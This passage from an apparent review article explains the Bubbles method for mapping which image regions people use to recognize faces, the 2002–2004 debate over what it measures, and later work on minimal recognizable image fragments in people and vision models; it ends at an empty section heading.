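The second test looks for large patches. The researcher sets a lower threshold and checks whether any connected region above it is bigger than chance would normally produce. This test is better at finding broad, weak regions, which may have no peak above 3.8. But a significant result applies to the patch as a whole, so the researcher cannot conclude that every pixel in it matters.

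Researchers can also shuffle the answers to estimate what to expect by chance, as in the noise experiments. The random field tests avoid the need for shuffled maps, but they require a smooth map whose chance variation roughly follows a bell curve. Neither method can show whether people use the same regions when the whole face is visible, which critics of Bubbles soon questioned.

### Pigeons, a patient and a game of trust

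Bubbles works even with observers who cannot understand instructions, because the formula uses only the masks and the observer's answers. In *Applying bubbles to localize features that control pigeons' visual discrimination behavior*, Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) trained pigeons on two of the 2001 tasks, telling happy faces from neutral ones and men from women. Like people, the birds used different features for the two tasks.

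The overlap with the features people had used is harder to interpret. Any animal that learns to detect smiles is likely to end up using the mouth, because a smile changes the mouth more than the forehead, so the overlap might not mean that pigeons and people see faces in a similar way. The change between tasks is more informative about the method, because the birds did not know what a face was supposed to express, yet their maps still fitted what they had learned.

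A patient known as SM had trouble recognizing fear because disease had damaged her amygdala, a structure involved in judging emotions from faces, on both sides of the brain. For ten years nobody knew how the damage caused this. In 2005, researchers used Bubbles to compare her with ten people without brain damage. SM made much less use of the eyes in a face when judging emotions, but she used the same information as the others when judging gender.

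The researchers then recorded SM's eye movements on complete faces and found that she did not spontaneously look at the eyes, whatever the expression. This mattered most for fear, which people recognize mainly from the eyes. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear became entirely normal. The instruction tested, on faces with no mask over them, whether her neglect of the eyes caused her trouble recognizing fear, as the bubbles image had suggested. Without that test, the researchers could not have told whether SM's unusual map showed the cause of her trouble or a side effect of it.

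Healthy people also differ in how much they use the eyes. In 2018, Royer and colleagues tested 50 people with Bubbles and found that those who were better at recognizing faces tended to rely more on the eye region. This is a correlation, so it remains unclear whether using the eyes makes people better at recognizing faces or people who are good at it learn to use the eyes.

In *The facial information underlying economic decision-making* (Ledrou-Paquet, Fiset and colleagues, 2026), 53 people played a game in which they decided whether to trust a partner with money. They saw their partners' faces through bubbles. The facial regions that influenced their decisions were similar to those people use when asked directly how trustworthy a face looks.

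Ledrou-Paquet and colleagues then made small changes to those features and showed the altered faces to people. The changes affected both how trustworthy the faces seemed and how people handled their money. This makes it unlikely that the original map was only a product of looking through holes. The experiment doesn't show that every region in the map matters on a complete face. The researchers also want the result repeated with real faces from a wider range of people.

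### Noticing that there is a face

In the 2001 experiment, people always knew they were looking at a face. To find out what people use to detect a face, a researcher also has to include pictures without faces, and the choice of those pictures can affect the result.

*The Deceptively Simple N170 Reflects Network Information Processing Mechanisms* describes an experiment in which 16 people looked through ten bubbles at either a face or a noise texture and said which it was, while researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. The texture had the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as a face. On texture trials, bubbles sometimes fell where an eye would have been in a face, so the researchers could separate a response to an eye from a response to that part of the screen. For each trial, they counted the visible pixels of each eye and compared both counts with the brain's response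 and the person's answer.

Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Role of Key Facial Features for Face Detection*, used scrambled faces as the pictures without a face. Twenty people completed 3,000 trials, in which they either said whether a picture contained a face or chose which of two pictures did. The eyes, nose and mouth all helped in all five bands, and the eyes had the highest scores. It makes sense that several features helped, since any one recognizable part is enough to tell a face from a scrambled one.

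That result might not hold when the alternative is more face-like than scrambled patches. *The eyes are central to face detection* (Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test, with three experiments in which people distinguished faces from noise, from other objects and from real-world categories. The eye region was the most useful in every comparison, particularly in fine detail.

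The 2026 paper also suggests that detecting a face and identifying it may rely on shared mechanisms, because the same information is useful for both. The evidence for this is weaker. Two separate processes could both use the eyes because eyes are easy to distinguish from other things and also differ between people. Testing an ideal observer on the same detection tasks would show how much of the preference for the eyes comes from the pictures.

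If face detection and recognition share mechanisms, the finding could explain why some people with prosopagnosia, who have great difficulty recognizing faces, are also poor at detecting them. Côté and colleagues propose that these patients fail to extract information from the eyes, which would impair both abilities. They ran the 2025 experiments to prepare for studying such patients. As with SM, a useful test would be to direct the patients' attention to the eyes of complete faces and see whether they improve.

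## The dispute over what Bubbles measures, 2002 to 2004

A Bubbles analysis usually ends with a picture of the face that shows only the high-scoring regions. Bonnar and colleagues call this picture the effective stimulus and describe it as a concrete image of the information the visual system uses. But people might use other parts of the face, or fewer, when they can see the whole face. Gosselin and Schyns argued about this from 2002 to 2004 with Murray and Gold, whose earlier work used added noise.

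### Represented, available and potent information

In 2002 Gosselin and Schyns proposed that added noise and Bubbles reveal different things and so complement each other. Murray and Gold set out the proposal's three terms:

- Represented information is what a classification image recovers, the features in the observer's template.
- Available information is whatever in the stimulus objectively separates the right answer from the wrong one. An ideal observer uses all of it.
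- Potent information is what a bubbles image recovers.

Gosselin and Schyns suggested that potent information is the overlap between represented and available information. The people who saw an S in pure noise represented the letter, but none of it was available in the noise. In the study by Vinette, Gosselin and Schyns, the sides of the face were available, but participants mostly neglected them. Neither the S nor the sides of the face would count as potent, but the eyes would, because they distinguish faces and people look for them.

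Gosselin and Schyns kept using these terms. Belanger (2012) summarizes an editorial they wrote in 2004, which has a chart sorting studies by whether they measured represented or potent information. Belanger finds it unclear why the chart leaves out available information. The reason may be that available information is a property of the pictures, so a researcher can calculate it without testing anyone.

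Murray and Gold objected that the proposal, though it seems sensible, never clearly defined "overlap". A person might give weight to an informative place but in the wrong direction, taking a bright patch as a sign of "X" when it is a sign of "Y". The place is then both represented and available, but seeing it makes the person's answers worse. Murray and Gold worked out the bubbles image of the simplest observer to find out what the overlap would have to be.

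### The bubbles image of a linear observer

A linear observer answers "X" if the weighted sum of the pixels, plus internal noise, reaches a criterion. To keep the derivation simple, each opening is at first a single pixel. Let I<sub>X</sub> and I<sub>Y</sub> be the two signals, measured as differences from mid-grey so that a hidden pixel counts as zero. T is the template, and × means multiplying two images pixel by pixel.

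1. When signal X is on the screen, a visible pixel adds its brightness times its weight to the total, and a hidden pixel adds nothing. The effect of opening each pixel is therefore given by T × I<sub>X</sub>.

2. If each pixel has only a small influence, the chance of the answer "X" rises almost in a straight line with that effect. The masks on trials where the observer correctly answers "X" then have an average of

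   constant + k (T × I<sub>X</sub>)

3. When signal Y is on the screen, the correct answer is "Y", and a higher total makes that answer less likely. The masks on these correct trials have an average of

   constant − k (T × I<sub>Y</sub>)

4. The bubbles image adds up the masks from all the correct trials and divides by the sum of all the masks. That sum is nearly the same everywhere, because the openings fall at random, so the result is

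   u + v (T × (I<sub>X</sub> − I<sub>Y</sub>))

Here u is the score of a place that makes no difference to the observer's accuracy, and v is a scale factor that depends on factors such as internal noise. The last step requires k to be the same for both signals, which is true if the observer is unbiased, giving the two answers equally often, and the total varies by the same amount from trial to trial with either signal.

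Real bubbles have soft edges and cover many pixels, which adds two blurs to the formula:

E[B] = u + v [b ∗ b ∗ (T × (I<sub>X</sub> − I<sub>Y</sub>))]

E[B] is the expected value of the bubbles image, b is the shape of a single bubble, and ∗ is convolution, which here means blurring by that shape. The first blur occurs because a bubble centred on one pixel also reveals its neighbours, so the bubble's effect on the answer depends on the whole area around that pixel. The second occurs because the researcher adds up soft-edged masks instead of marking the bubbles' centres.

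Blurring twice with the same Gaussian bubble is the same as blurring once with a bubble 1.4 times as wide. In band 4 of the face experiments, a single useful point would therefore leave a mark about 63% as wide as the picture. This is another reason not to give much weight to the similarity of the coarse maps for naming, gender and expression.

The three-pixel example from the noise experiments shows another implication of the formula. The signals differ at pixels 1 and 2 but not at pixel 3. Suppose these pixels are part of a much larger picture, so each has little influence, and the observer also gives a large weight to the useless pixel 3.

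| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal template, I<sub>X</sub> − I<sub>Y</sub> | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Observer's template, T | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Classification image, in proportion | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Bubbles image above u, in proportion, before blurring | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The bubbles image correctly shows that pixel 1 helps the observer twice as much as pixel 2. It does not show that brightness at pixel 2 favours the answer "Y", because it records only whether a place helped. Pixel 3 has the largest weight but is missing from the image, because it is the same grey as the mask and revealing it changes nothing on the screen.

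A linear observer's bubbles image would also be blank wherever both signals had the same bright spot. Revealing that spot would push the observer towards "X" on every trial, which would help when the signal was X and hurt equally when it was Y.

So for a linear observer, the overlap of represented and available information is the template multiplied by the ideal template. Where a weight has the opposite sign to the ideal, the product is negative and the place scores below u. A researcher who has the classification image and knows the signals can use the formula to calculate the bubbles image for any size of bubble, but cannot recover the whole template from the bubbles image. Murray and Gold concluded that Bubbles is superfluous wherever the linear observer is an adequate model.

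### Is the linear observer too simple?

Gosselin and Schyns replied in *No troubles with bubbles* (2004) that the linear observer was not general enough to set standards for research on how people categorize what they see. In *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004), Murray and Gold argued that many nonlinear models behave almost linearly when the stimuli vary only a little. They also pointed out that the pixels in the derivation could stand for any set of measurements, such as the contents of separate frequency bands, as long as the observer adds them with fixed weights.

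Later research gives Gosselin and Schyns some support. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, Neri (2015) grants that models based on a linear template explain a remarkable amount, but argues that they cannot account for even the basic operations of human vision. This weakens the claim that Bubbles is superfluous, but it does not support the idea that potent information is the overlap of the other two kinds of information, because the only proof of that idea assumes a linear observer.

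The idea can fail for other observers. In Ahumada's task with two lines, the left line never moves, so it contains no information about the answer, but people who compare the lines still need to see it. If a mask hid the left line, they would make more mistakes, so the line would appear in the bubbles image and be potent without being available. Murray and Gold did not run this experiment, but the prediction follows from what the noise experiments had shown about how people do the task.

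Gosselin and Schyns accepted the formula but denied that a bubbles image loses anything important. Murray and Gold report that Gosselin and Schyns suggested using single-pixel bubbles, which removes the blur, and then dividing the bubbles image by the ideal template. In the three-pixel example, subtracting u and then dividing 2 by 1 and 1 by −1 recovers the first two weights, 2 and −1. At pixel 3, the division is 0 by 0, which is undefined.

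This matters only if people use places where the signals are the same, and they often do. Besides the fixed line and the empty gaps in Kanizsa squares, Murray and Gold cite experiments in which people used parts of the screen they had been told were irrelevant, or moments just before and after a signal. They add that people always make some use of the area around an informative region, probably because they are unsure exactly where the region is.

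Dividing also works badly where the signals differ only slightly. Suppose that at a fourth pixel the difference between the signals is 0.01 and the observer's weight is 1. The pixel should then contribute 0.01 to the bubbles image. If chance variation changes that value by 0.05, dividing by 0.01 turns the error into 5, and the estimated weight could be 6 or −4. Also, nobody had run an experiment with single-pixel bubbles by 2004. Murray and Gold have the stronger argument, because the division can recover a template only where the two signals clearly differ, and the bubbles image was already informative in those places.

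### Kanizsa squares through 30 openings

The formula assumes that people use the same template whether they see a whole picture or a few fragments of it. Murray and Gold thought this assumption was the more serious problem and tested it with the "fat" and "thin" Kanizsa squares from the noise experiments. They used a version with a visible square and a fragmented version, in which the discs all face the same way.

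Three students at the University of Texas at Austin took part in the experiment without knowing its purpose. Each figure appeared for a fifth of a second through small bubbles, and the student pressed a key for "fat" or "thin". A sound then indicated whether the answer was right. The computer added bubbles after a mistake and removed some after two correct answers. This kept accuracy at about 71%, with an average of 30 bubbles. Each student did between 2,400 and 4,500 trials.

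In the fragmented version, every student's bubbles image had peaks at two or three of the discs. All three people in the noise experiment had relied on a single disc, and Murray had since found the same in five more people. In the version with a visible square, one of the three students used only one disc, whereas everyone in the noise experiments had used one or both of the square's vertical sides. The gaps between the discs were necessarily blank in all the bubbles images.

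Murray and Gold also used their formula to predict, from the earlier classification images, what the bubbles images would have looked like if the openings had not affected how people did the task. For the fragmented figures, the predicted map had a peak only at the top-left disc. The observed peaks at other discs therefore don't come from the mathematics of the method, and the students must have been doing the task differently with bubbles.

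Different people took part in the two experiments, and only three saw the figures through bubbles, which weakens the comparison. Still, of the 11 people who did the fragmented task, those three, and no others, used more than one disc. If the method made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 165. The figures also differed a little, because Murray and Gold used white discs instead of black ones and turned them by 10 degrees instead of 1.75, which made the shapes easier to tell apart. But they had obtained the original result again with white discs turned by up to 8 degrees, so these differences are unlikely to be the explanation.

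The evidence from the version with a visible square is weaker, since only one student departed from the earlier pattern.

### Why fragments change what people use

With 30 small openings, the top-left disc is often hidden. Somebody who normally looks only at that disc would then have to guess, unless another disc is visible. It makes sense to use whatever is visible, particularly when a sound after each trial rewards correct answers. The fragments also tend not to look like a square, so people can't judge the shape of its sides.

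Murray and Gold cite two similar findings. In 1998, Schwartz, Bayer and Pelli found that the regions people used to identify faces depended on which regions were covered with noise. The second finding is that people use only a narrow band of intermediate detail to identify an ordinary letter, but can identify it from any band when shown one band at a time. This is relevant to the face experiments because they sampled several bands separately.

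A variation on the earlier example with four places shows that a bubbles image can also leave open whether people use a region when they see the whole picture. Divide a picture into three regions, A, B and C, and let each mask show each region with a probability of one half, independently of the others. Three observers have to name the picture, and always fail if they don't see what they need:

- The pooling observer can name the picture from A or B alone, and combines them when both are visible.
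- The conjunctive observer needs A and B together.
- The fallback observer uses only A when A is visible, and turns to B when A is hidden.

At least one of A and B is visible on three-quarters of the trials, and both are visible on a quarter. These proportions give the observers' overall accuracy. When A is visible, the pooling and fallback observers are always right, but the conjunctive observer is right only if B is visible too, which happens half the time.

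| Accuracy when this region is visible | Pooling | Conjunctive | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

All three maps rise 0.25 above overall accuracy at A and B, and are flat at C. The conjunctive observer is less accurate overall, but an experimenter would normally correct for this by showing more of the picture. If each region were visible 87% of the time, the conjunctive observer would also be right on 75% of trials. Its map would then rise by only about 0.12, but an inattentive observer's map would be shallow too.

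The researcher can identify the conjunctive observer from the same trials by looking at pairs of regions. When A is visible and B is hidden, the conjunctive observer is always wrong and the other two are always right. The standard bubbles image does not show this information, but the records of the masks and answers contain it.

No such analysis can distinguish the pooling observer from the fallback observer, because they are right and wrong on exactly the same trials. But when the whole picture is visible, the pooling observer uses both A and B, while the fallback observer uses only A. Adding noise to the whole picture could distinguish them, because noise at B would affect the pooling observer's answers but not the fallback observer's, as long as the noise left A clear enough to use. The classification image would then show both A and B for the pooling observer, but only A for the fallback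 observer.

The students who saw the fragmented Kanizsa figures may have been fallback observers who, like the people in the noise experiments, preferred one disc and used others only when they had to. In that case, whether the bubbles changed their strategy depends partly on what "strategy" means. Either way, the bubbles image does not show what they use in the complete figure. Neural networks raise a related problem, because a masked picture may be unlike anything they were trained on.

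### The whole-face control

Gosselin and Schyns had foreseen this objection in 2001 and run a control experiment on identifying faces. People saw either the whole face, only the regions that had helped in the main experiment, or only the regions that had not. At every display time tested, people did about as well with the helpful regions as with the whole face, and much worse with the unhelpful ones. Gosselin and Schyns concluded that the helpful regions were the ones people use when they see a complete face.

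Murray and Gold raised a technical objection about contrast. The three kinds of picture had the same total contrast energy, which is the sum of the squared contrasts of all the pixels. This energy was spread across the whole face in one kind, but concentrated in the remaining regions in the partial faces. If the helpful regions held a quarter of a face's energy, for example, their contrast would have to double to make up for the missing parts. People did slightly but consistently better with the helpful regions than with the whole face, and Gosselin and Schyns themselves thought the higher contrast was probably the reason. With equal local contrast, people might have done worse with the helpful regions alone, perhaps much worse.

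The objection is sound, although the experiment doesn't show how large the effect was. It applies only to the comparison between the helpful regions and the whole face. The unhelpful regions also gained contrast when the rest of the face disappeared, and people still did badly with them. So the control shows that people had trouble identifying a face without the regions that Bubbles had picked out.

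Murray and Gold's other objection is more damaging, because better-matched pictures would not remove it. People might do equally well with the helpful regions and the whole face without using the same parts of both. A fallback observer ignores B when A is visible, but would still pass the test because both the complete picture and A and B together lead to the right answer. People might also use a wider area of the whole face but combine the information less efficiently. Or the extra information in a whole face might help them, but neighbouring features might make each other harder to see, cancelling the benefit.

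These alternatives are speculative for faces, and Murray and Gold did not test them. But the Kanizsa experiment makes the fallback explanation plausible, and the control cannot rule it out. The control shows that the helpful regions together are sufficient at raised contrast, and that the other regions are not. It does not show whether people use every helpful region when they see a complete face. SM's case is better evidence on that point, because the researchers recorded her gaze on whole faces and then changed where she looked.

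### Does noise change what people use?

Murray and Gold gave three reasons to doubt that added noise changes how people do a task, as openings might. If it did, the classification images could be the misleading ones. First, noise leaves the whole picture on the screen, so it doesn't force people to switch between parts. Second, the visual system is already noisy, so moderate extra noise makes the task harder without making it a different kind of task. Third, as the noise gets stronger, the contrast energy people need rises in a straight line, as expected if their templates stayed equally efficient. This straight-line rise holds for nearly every task researchers have tested, including the Kanizsa squares.

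The straight line is good evidence but not conclusive, because different templates can be equally efficient. In the three-pixel example, an observer with weights of 2, −1 and 0 has an efficiency of 0.9, and so does one with weights of 1, −2 and 0. If people switched from one to the other as the noise got stronger, the line would stay straight.

Gosselin and Schyns replied to all three points. By Murray and Gold's account, the two argued that bubbles disrupt the task more than noise only if the bubbles are too large. They also pointed out that people are used to seeing objects partly hidden by other objects. Murray and Gold answered that a nearer object usually hides one large, continuous part of a farther one, and that people don't normally identify faces through 25 small holes. That is true, but few people normally identify faces through random speckle either, and how natural a picture looks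 is a poor guide to whether people use the same parts of it.

Gosselin and Schyns answered the point about the straight line with a new experiment on identifying faces. With more bubbles, people needed less contrast in the underlying face, but the contrast energy that reached the screen stayed about the same. Gosselin and Schyns took this as evidence that people used the same information however many bubbles there were.

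Murray and Gold found this plausible but noted that nobody had proved that a constant strategy would produce such a result, although others had proved the equivalent for added noise. They also objected that the experiment used 400 to 700 very small bubbles, while earlier experiments had used about 25 medium-sized ones. With hundreds of tiny openings, some part of every feature is nearly always visible, so people have little reason to switch strategies. In the extreme case, where the openings are too small to see, adding more of them would only raise the contrast of the whole face. The result therefore supports Bubbles with many tiny openings, a version researchers had not been using.

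In another experiment, Gosselin and Schyns compared Bubbles with added noise on a face identification task and found that people used roughly similar information in both. This is the right kind of comparison, but Murray and Gold argue that the classification image was computed incorrectly. The task had many faces and only two answers. A linear observer would normally need a separate template for each face, so the researcher has to compute a separate map for each combination of face and answer. Gosselin and Schyns instead pooled the noise for each answer across all the faces.

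Murray and Gold add that one task in which the methods agree can't show that they always agree, and that the Kanizsa square experiment had already shown that they sometimes don't. They are right, and they say the reply never discussed what that experiment implied about people's strategies. But one counterexample does not show how common the problem is. Researchers mostly used Bubbles with faces, so they would have learned more about their own results from a properly analysed comparison on faces than from more experiments with Kanizsa squares.

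### A gentler mask

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on part of a remedy. Gosselin and Schyns had moved towards many tiny openings, and Murray and Gold had proposed something similar in their first article. Their mask would multiply the contrast of each pixel by a random value around 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so most pixels would keep between 80% and 120% of their contrast. Against a mid-grey of 50, a pixel with a brightness of 80 would usually end up between 74 and 86. The whole picture would stay visible, so people would have no reason to use parts they normally ignore.

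Murray and Gold showed that, for a linear observer, such a mask would reveal the same information as bubbles. It would still leave a mid-grey area unchanged, so the gaps in a Kanizsa square would remain blank in the map. It would probably also take more trials, because changing an eye's contrast by a tenth affects people's answers much less than hiding the eye. Murray and Gold were still testing the idea when they wrote. Until someone solved these problems, they recommended added noise for most purposes. They accepted Bubbles as adequate for finding which places help people answer correctly, but warned that the openings themselves may affect which places those are.

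## The smallest image fragments people can recognize, 2016

In 2016, Ullman and colleagues searched for minimal images, which they also called minimal recognizable configurations (MIRCs), by testing fragments one at a time. This shows whether a particular fragment is enough by itself, which a bubbles image cannot show because it averages over thousands of random masks. In the earlier example with regions A, B and C, the search would find two minimal images, A and B, if either is enough for the observer, and one containing both if the observer needs both.

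### Cutting down ten pictures

The search began with ten greyscale pictures: an eagle, a horse, a fly, an eye, a car, a bicycle, a ship, an aeroplane, a pair of glasses and a man in a suit. Each was 50 by 50 samples, where a sample is one independent brightness value. Ullman and colleagues smoothly enlarged every patch to 100 by 100 pixels before showing it, which added no detail.

Each patch had five descendants. Four were made by cropping 20% at one of the corners, and the fifth showed the same view at 20% lower resolution. The researchers tested these descendants on other people only if at least half of the viewers could name the object in the patch. A minimal image is a patch that reaches this 50% threshold when none of its descendants does, and those descendants are called its sub-minimal images.

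Successive cuts reduce the side of a patch from 50 samples to 40, 32, 26, 20, 16 and then 13. Each of the six cuts can be made in five ways, so every picture has 15,625 possible sequences of cuts, although many lead to nearly the same patch. The researchers abandoned branches early, so they had to test only 3,553 patches for all ten pictures.

This shortcut assumes that recognition is monotonic, meaning that removing information from an unrecognizable patch never makes it recognizable. That is sensible for people, but it could occasionally fail, for example if a crop removed a confusing piece of background. The search would then miss any minimal images further down the branch. The minimal images it did find would still fit the definition, which refers only to a patch's immediate descendants. The assumption is riskier for classifiers, since ResNet50 correctly classified a ladybug from a few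 pixels but labeled it a newt when a few more appeared.

The experiment needed 14,008 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person took part only once and saw only one patch from each picture, because anyone who had already seen more of the eagle, for example, might have recognized a smaller piece of it from memory. People could look at each patch for as long as they liked.

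About 30 people saw each patch, so the recognition rates are rough estimates. If half of all people could recognize a patch, the rate among 30 viewers would usually fall between 32% and 68%. Some patches near the criterion must therefore have ended up on the wrong side of it. Ullman and colleagues found that the results did not depend much on the exact criterion, which suggests that these mistakes had little effect overall.

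### A sharp drop

The search found an average of 15.1 minimal images per picture. A typical one was about 15 samples across, so it had about 225 samples, less than a tenth of the 2,500 in the original. Some showed a small part of the object, such as the horse's head, and others showed more of it at low resolution. Hiding one minimal image usually left others visible, so people did not normally need any particular one to recognize the whole picture.

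One minimal image shows the neck and chest of the man in the suit. *Full interpretation of minimal images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2018) reports that 64% of viewers recognized it, but only 3% recognized a slightly reduced version without the left edge of the tie. With 30 viewers, that is about 19 people against one, far too large a difference to be due to chance. In another pair, the recognition rate fell from 79% to zero when the cut removed a sharp corner where two outlines met.

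For each minimal image, Ullman and colleagues calculated the largest drop in recognition between it and any of its five descendants. These drops averaged 57 percentage points. Picking the largest of five rough measurements exaggerates the drop somewhat. If all five descendants had a true recognition rate of 30%, the lowest of the five measured rates would average about 20%, so chance might account for some ten of the 57 points. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* uses the smallest of the five drops instead, which gives a lower figure for the same patch.

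Ullman and colleagues describe the change that causes the drop as minute. It is small compared with the original picture, but shortening the patch's sides by 20% removes 36% of its remaining samples. The collapse in recognition at one particular step is still striking, because earlier cuts of the same proportion left the object recognizable.

The sharpness of the drop also suggests that different people rely on similar features. A minimal image and its descendants were shown to different people. If each person had needed a different part of the object, the recognition rate would have declined gradually as parts disappeared.

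### Testing the models of 2016

Ullman and colleagues then tested several computer models on the fragments, all among the best of their kind at the time. One was HMAX, a model of how the primate visual system processes images. The others came from computer vision and included deep convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters.

The researchers measured the models' performance by average precision. A model scores every test picture for how much it looks like, say, a horse, and the pictures are ranked from highest score to lowest. The precision at each real horse is the proportion of pictures up to and including that one that are horses, and the average precision is the mean of these values. If there are two horses, ranked first and third, the average precision is the mean of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83. Average precision depends on how many other pictures are in the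 test, so it cannot be compared directly with the percentage of people who can name a fragment.

After training on whole objects, the models had an average precision of 0.84 on new pictures of whole objects but only 0.07 on minimal images. After training on patches instead, they reached 0.74 on minimal images. Much of the original failure therefore came from not training the models on small, blurred fragments. People had no special training for the task, but they had spent their lives looking at distant and partly hidden objects.

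Patch training did much less for the recognition gap, the drop from a minimal image to its sub-minimal image:

| Observer | Average recognition gap |
|---|---|
| People | 0.71 |
| Models trained on whole objects | 0.14 |
| Models trained on patches | 0.20 |

Measuring a gap for a model requires a threshold, because the model gives a score rather than a yes or no. In a later test of the same kind, people recognized 88% of 12 minimal images, so Ben-Yosef and colleagues chose a threshold that 11 of the 12 would pass. They then counted how many sub-minimal images also passed. With this threshold, the model does about as well as people on the minimal images, so the two can differ only in how much their recognition drops on the sub-minimal ones.

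The human gap of 0.71 is larger than the 0.57 from the search, even though 0.57 is an average of the largest drops, because Ullman and colleagues picked pairs in which people had recognized the minimal image especially often and the sub-minimal image especially seldom. Picking pairs this way is good for finding fragments where human recognition clearly changes, but it doesn't give the gap for a typical minimal image.

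The selection also makes the comparison with the models uneven. Suppose that a fragment can be trimmed in ten ways, and that two of the trims reduce a person's recognition from 0.9 to 0.2 while the other eight make no difference. A network behaves the same way, but its two critical trims are unrelated to the person's. If a researcher tests both on the person's two critical trims, the person's gap will be 0.70. Each of those trims has only a one in five chance of being critical for the network, so the network's average gap will be 0.14, even though its recognition is just as fragile.

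This invented example matches the models' actual gap of 0.14 by coincidence, and the actual gap may have had a different cause. To find out whether a network has sharp drops of its own, researchers have to search for that network's minimal images, as *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* later did.

The results therefore only partly support Ullman and colleagues' conclusion that the models lacked both features and processes that people use. Even after training on patches, the models were not sensitive to the same small changes as people. This is weaker evidence of missing processes than of missing features, because a model might go through similar steps with different features.

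Ullman and colleagues suggested that the models they tested might lack a top-down stage, in which knowledge of an object helps to interpret the image. The models were feed-forward, meaning that information passes once from the image to the answer. In people, a first pass might only produce candidates, such as "possibly a horse's head". Knowledge of horses would then guide a closer look for the mane, eye and mouth in the right arrangement. Ullman and colleagues based this proposal on early modelling work and left open whether the brain does this.

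### Naming the parts inside a fragment

People who recognized a minimal image could generally name its parts too. Ben-Yosef and colleagues asked people to identify the parts of minimal images and found that they consistently labelled an average of eight per image. In the fragment of the man in the suit, people could point out the knot of the tie, both its edges and the line where the shirt met the jacket.

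That does not show whether people identify the parts before or after they recognize the whole. Someone who has already recognized a man in a suit knows to look for a tie. Ben-Yosef and colleagues argue that the parts contribute to recognition because a minimal image contains no unnecessary information. This is roughly right, but the search tested only reductions of 20%, so a minimal image could still contain a few details that people don't need.

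They built a model to test whether finding the parts could explain the sharp drop. Given a patch and a suggested label, such as "horse's head", the model works as follows:

1. It finds points, edges and small regions that could be the eye, the mane, the mouth and so on.
2. It tries different combinations of these candidates and measures the relations between them, such as whether two edges are parallel or whether a point lies inside a region.
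3. It gives each combination a score for how well it matches the relations in its training examples, and keeps the best one.

The researchers chose many of the relations by comparing minimal images with their sub-minimal images. When a cut had separated two connected edges, for instance, they checked whether other pairs of images differed in the same way and whether adding the relation improved the model. They also looked for relations that distinguished real examples from patches that fooled existing models. The final list had 14 relations. When the model used only the simplest of them, the parts it marked on a horse's head overlapped with those a person had marked by an average of 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the full list, the overlap was 0.61, compared with 0.75 between two people.

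Ben-Yosef and colleagues then measured the recognition gap on new examples of two kinds of fragment, using 12 minimal and 20 sub-minimal images of each:

| | People | Convolutional network | Parts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Man in a suit | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The parts model came very close to the human gap, but it had two advantages over the network. People had marked the parts in its 120 training examples of each fragment, whereas the network learned only which patches belonged to the class. The researchers had also chosen the model's relations partly because the cuts that stopped people recognizing a fragment disrupted those relations. The experiment shows that checking parts and relations can produce a drop about as sharp as the human one, but not that people recognize fragments this way or that a network could not learn to.

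A further experiment provides better evidence about people. The researchers redrew minimal images as simple sketches, then changed only one relation. People recognized a sketch of the suit 57% of the time when the outline of the tie had a sharp bend, but only 14% of the time without it. In another image, recolouring at most four pixels to match their neighbours removed a dark spot and reduced recognition from 67% to 32%. These changes removed very little of the image, so people must have been using the altered details, or something closely tied to them, to recognize the fragments. In a whole photograph of a man in a suit, the bend in the tie is probably one clue among many.

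### Recognition that takes seconds

If people need a second, top-down stage to recognize minimal images, recognizing them should take longer than recognizing whole objects. In *What Takes the Brain so Long*, Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020) showed ten minimal images to 332 students for different lengths of time. In some conditions, a scrambled version of the image appeared immediately afterwards to cut short any lingering visual impression. (Psychologists call this masking, but it is unrelated to the masks in Bubbles.) The students could take as long as they wanted to answer.

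| Viewing time | Recognized, with a scrambled image afterwards | Recognized, with nothing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18% | 45% |
| 0.5 seconds | 45% | 48% |
| 1 second | 50% | 59% |
| 2 seconds | 60% | 59% |
| Until the student answered | not tested | 69% |

A separate group recognized 73% of the whole objects after seeing each for a twentieth of a second, followed by a scrambled image. At a fifth of a second, they recognized 99%.

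People also needed time to recognize patches slightly larger than the minimal images. They recognized 93% of these patches with unlimited viewing time, but only 34% when each was shown for a fifth of a second, followed by a scrambled image.

Recognition varied widely among the ten images. When a scrambled image followed, recognition of the car rose from 31% at a fifth of a second to 86% at half a second, but recognition of the horse never exceeded 40% in any of the timed conditions. Even with unlimited time, only 46% of the students recognized the man in the suit, which is below the 50% criterion used in the original search. The same ten images had averaged 80% online, compared with 69% in the laboratory. Benoni and colleagues suggest that the fixed viewing size in the laboratory may not have been ideal. Whether a fragment counts as minimal depends partly on the test conditions.

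Benoni and colleagues favour the top-down search for parts as the explanation for the delay, after considering three alternatives. The students might have been moving their eyes to collect details from different places, but the images were small and in the centre of view, and the students had been told to keep looking at a central mark. They might have been gathering evidence over time, as people do when judging which way a cloud of flickering dots is moving. Benoni and colleagues doubt this because the fragments did not change and the students had thousands of possible answers, not two. The students were also not filling in hidden parts of an object in the usual sense, since nothing covered the fragments, and recognition took longer than in studies of partly covered objects.

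The argument about gathering evidence is not very strong. The brain's response to an unchanging image varies from moment to moment, so looking for longer could help by averaging out the variation. The brain could still gather evidence this way when there are many possible answers, though the process would be harder to model.

Eye movements have also become harder to rule out as an explanation. In *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021) proposed that the interaction between eye movements and the retina can account for how people perceive these fragments. According to Medical Xpress' *Eye tracking during visual challenges reveals neural encoding* (2022), this would explain why a blurred object takes time to recognize, since people have to scan it with their eyes. Eye movements change the signals from the eye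 even when the image is still. Small eye movements and a top-down search could both contribute, and recognition rates at different viewing times cannot separate their effects. The timing results do make it unlikely that a single fast pass through the visual system is enough to recognize most minimal images.

### What changes in the brain

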